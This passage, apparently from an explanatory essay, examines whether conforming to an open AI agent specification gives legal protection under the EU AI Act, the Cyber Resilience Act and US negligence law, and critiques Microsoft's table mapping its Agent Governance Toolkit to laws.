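Under the EU AI Act's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), regulators must presume that a high-risk AI system meets a legal requirement if it conforms to a harmonised standard covering that requirement. A regulator who disagrees must show how the system fails to meet the requirement.

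The European Commission described how harmonised standards are made in a reply to the EU's Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard from one or more of three official bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. They write it, and the Commission reviews it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption depends on that publication. Each AI standard will also have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, according to a separate Commission FAQ.

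CEN and CENELEC, which are writing the AI standards, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated to 21 October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard so far, EN 18286 on quality management. It took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). EN 18286 covers how a provider organizes its work, so following it creates no presumption that the product's logs, human oversight or security comply with the law.

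ACS creates no presumption of conformity. The Commission didn't request it, none of the three official European bodies wrote it, and the Official Journal has no reference to it. Adding every profile wouldn't change that. Those bodies could use parts of ACS in their own standard, but the presumption would then come from that standard.

A vendor can still use ACS as evidence, because harmonised standards are voluntary and companies may show compliance in other ways. But the vendor has to make the whole argument itself. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group for open agent technology, similarly warns developers in *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* that following an open specification doesn't automatically prove legal compliance.

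Which rules apply also depends on what the agent does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) sorts agents into nine categories of use and matches their actions to the laws those actions trigger. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act. But since August 2026 the Act has required the agent's provider to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The vendor could implement every ACS profile and still break the law by letting customers think they were writing to a person.

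### Microsoft's table of laws

Microsoft has a table that matches the levels of its Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) to several laws, with a column headed "What AGT conformance satisfies". To test these matches, suppose the vendor also sells an agent that screens job applicants, which the AI Act normally treats as a high-risk use. The table below compares Microsoft's reasons with what the vendor or its customer would still have to show.

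| Law | Lowest AGT level, with Microsoft's reason | What someone still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9, on managing risk | Baseline, because policies cover high-risk actions | That the provider looks for risks, tests the system and reduces the risks throughout its life |
| AI Act, Article 12, on logs | Baseline, because the log has a hash chain | That the log records the right events |
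| AI Act, Article 14, on human oversight | Standard, because the software can send decisions to a person | That the person understands the system and can overrule or stop it |
| DORA, EU rules on computer risk in finance | Standard, because of the log and the agent's identity | That the financial company protects the rest of its systems too |
| HIPAA, US rules on health data | Standard, because a policy governs tool calls | That someone wrote a policy limiting the agent to the data it needs |
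| FedRAMP High | Advanced, because of hardware keys and privilege rings | That the service meets around 400 controls and an agency authorizes it |

Microsoft's table describes the EU AI Act's *Article 12* as being about "tamper-evident logging", but the article doesn't mention tampering. It requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help identify risks and let people monitor the system. A hash chain goes beyond this by making tampering detectable, but the log it protects may still omit events the article covers. For example, if the hiring agent ranked applicants without calling a tool, an intact log of tool decisions could contain nothing about the ranking.

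The entry on human oversight is also odd because Microsoft sets the minimum at Standard, but the feature it cites is requirement B-3, which is already part of Baseline. None of the requirements Standard adds concerns human approval. In any case, a conformance test can show that the software can request a person's approval, but not that the person knows enough to disagree with the software.

Microsoft calls the table "indicative" and leaves the legal judgement to the customer's lawyers. Its *Compliance* page describes such mappings as "internal self-assessments, not third-party certifications". Those warnings are fair, and the table is a useful list of features for a lawyer to review. But another vendor could copy the table and leave out the warnings. A vendor that advertises "meets Article 12 of the EU AI Act" needs its own evidence for that claim.

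### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, most of which apply from December 2027. The product's main function determines who must assess it, whereas AGT lets the vendor pick the level. Manufacturers of ordinary products may assess themselves. For "important" products in Class I, such as password managers and operating systems, self-assessment is enough only if the manufacturer fully applies a harmonised standard or an approved equivalent. Otherwise the manufacturer needs an outside assessor. Class II products, such as firewalls, always need outside assessment or an approved certificate. The Commission can also make European certification compulsory for "critical" products such as smartcards.

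A harmonised standard can therefore save the manufacturer of a Class I product the cost of an outside assessment, but ACS can't, for the same reasons it creates no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

A refund agent that the shop installs on its own computers is probably an ordinary product, so the vendor could do the assessment itself. A product's class depends on its main function, regardless of how much money it can spend. A Guardian sold separately is harder to classify. If its main function counted as preventing intrusions, it would be in Class II and would need outside assessment, even though the agent it watches would not. If the vendor offers the agent only as an online service, the Act may not apply.

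### Reasonable care and unused protections

A shop might also argue that the vendor was negligent for leaving out a protection that ACS describes. The vendor would reply that the protection was optional and that most competitors left it out too. The classic American case on this argument is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges along the New Jersey coast when the barges sank in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed a forecast that would have led them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

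Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but courts don't have to accept it as sufficient. In a 1947 case, Hand described the choice as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose failing closed would cost $300 a year in delayed refunds, while failing open carries a 5% annual chance of a $20,000 fraud during an outage. The expected loss from fraud is $1,000 a year, so failing open looks careless even though it is the ACS default. The vendor could still point out that experts chose that default. If the missing protection were a SHOULD item, the shop could ask for evidence that the vendor had weighed the consequences of skipping it, as Bradner's definition requires.

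The omission must also have caused the loss. A radio would have kept the barges out of the storm, but a signed log wouldn't have stopped the $4,000 refund, so the shop would have to show that a better log would have exposed the fraud in time to prevent later losses. The shop could much more easily connect the first payment to a missing provenance check or payment cap.

An even bigger obstacle is that many US courts don't allow negligence claims between contracting parties for purely financial losses, because they expect the contract to divide that risk. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software and don't require proof of carelessness. But they compensate individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't cover the shop's refund.

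Some legislatures have given particular standards more weight. Since 2018, Ohio companies have had a defence against certain data breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conform to a framework named in the law, such as NIST's. The law does not name any agent standard.

Two bank fraud cases come closer to the refund agent. In 2009, thieves took about $589,000 from the account of Patco, a construction company in Maine. The bank's software had flagged the payments as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank was checking the warnings. An appeals court decided in 2012 that the bank's security was not commercially reasonable. Thieves also took $440,000 from Choice Escrow, a Missouri company whose bank had offered a setting requiring two people to approve each transfer. Choice Escrow had turned it down in writing, and in 2014 another appeals court ruled that it had to bear the loss.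 Both courts applied special rules for bank transfers, which wouldn't directly cover a card refund by an agent.

New York's highest court used similar reasoning about a physical product in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A bus company had declined an optional reversing alarm, and a reversing bus later injured one of its drivers. The court held that a manufacturer isn't liable for leaving out an optional safety feature if the buyer knows the product well and knows the feature is available, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer is able to weigh the risks of going without it.

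A bank that buys a refund agent might well meet those conditions, but a small shop that has never heard of ACS-Audit wouldn't. A vendor that advertises its agent only as "conformant" would therefore find this defence hard to use against the shop. If the vendor gives the shop a form marked "Audit: no" and explains what that means, the shop could take on much of the risk by signing it.
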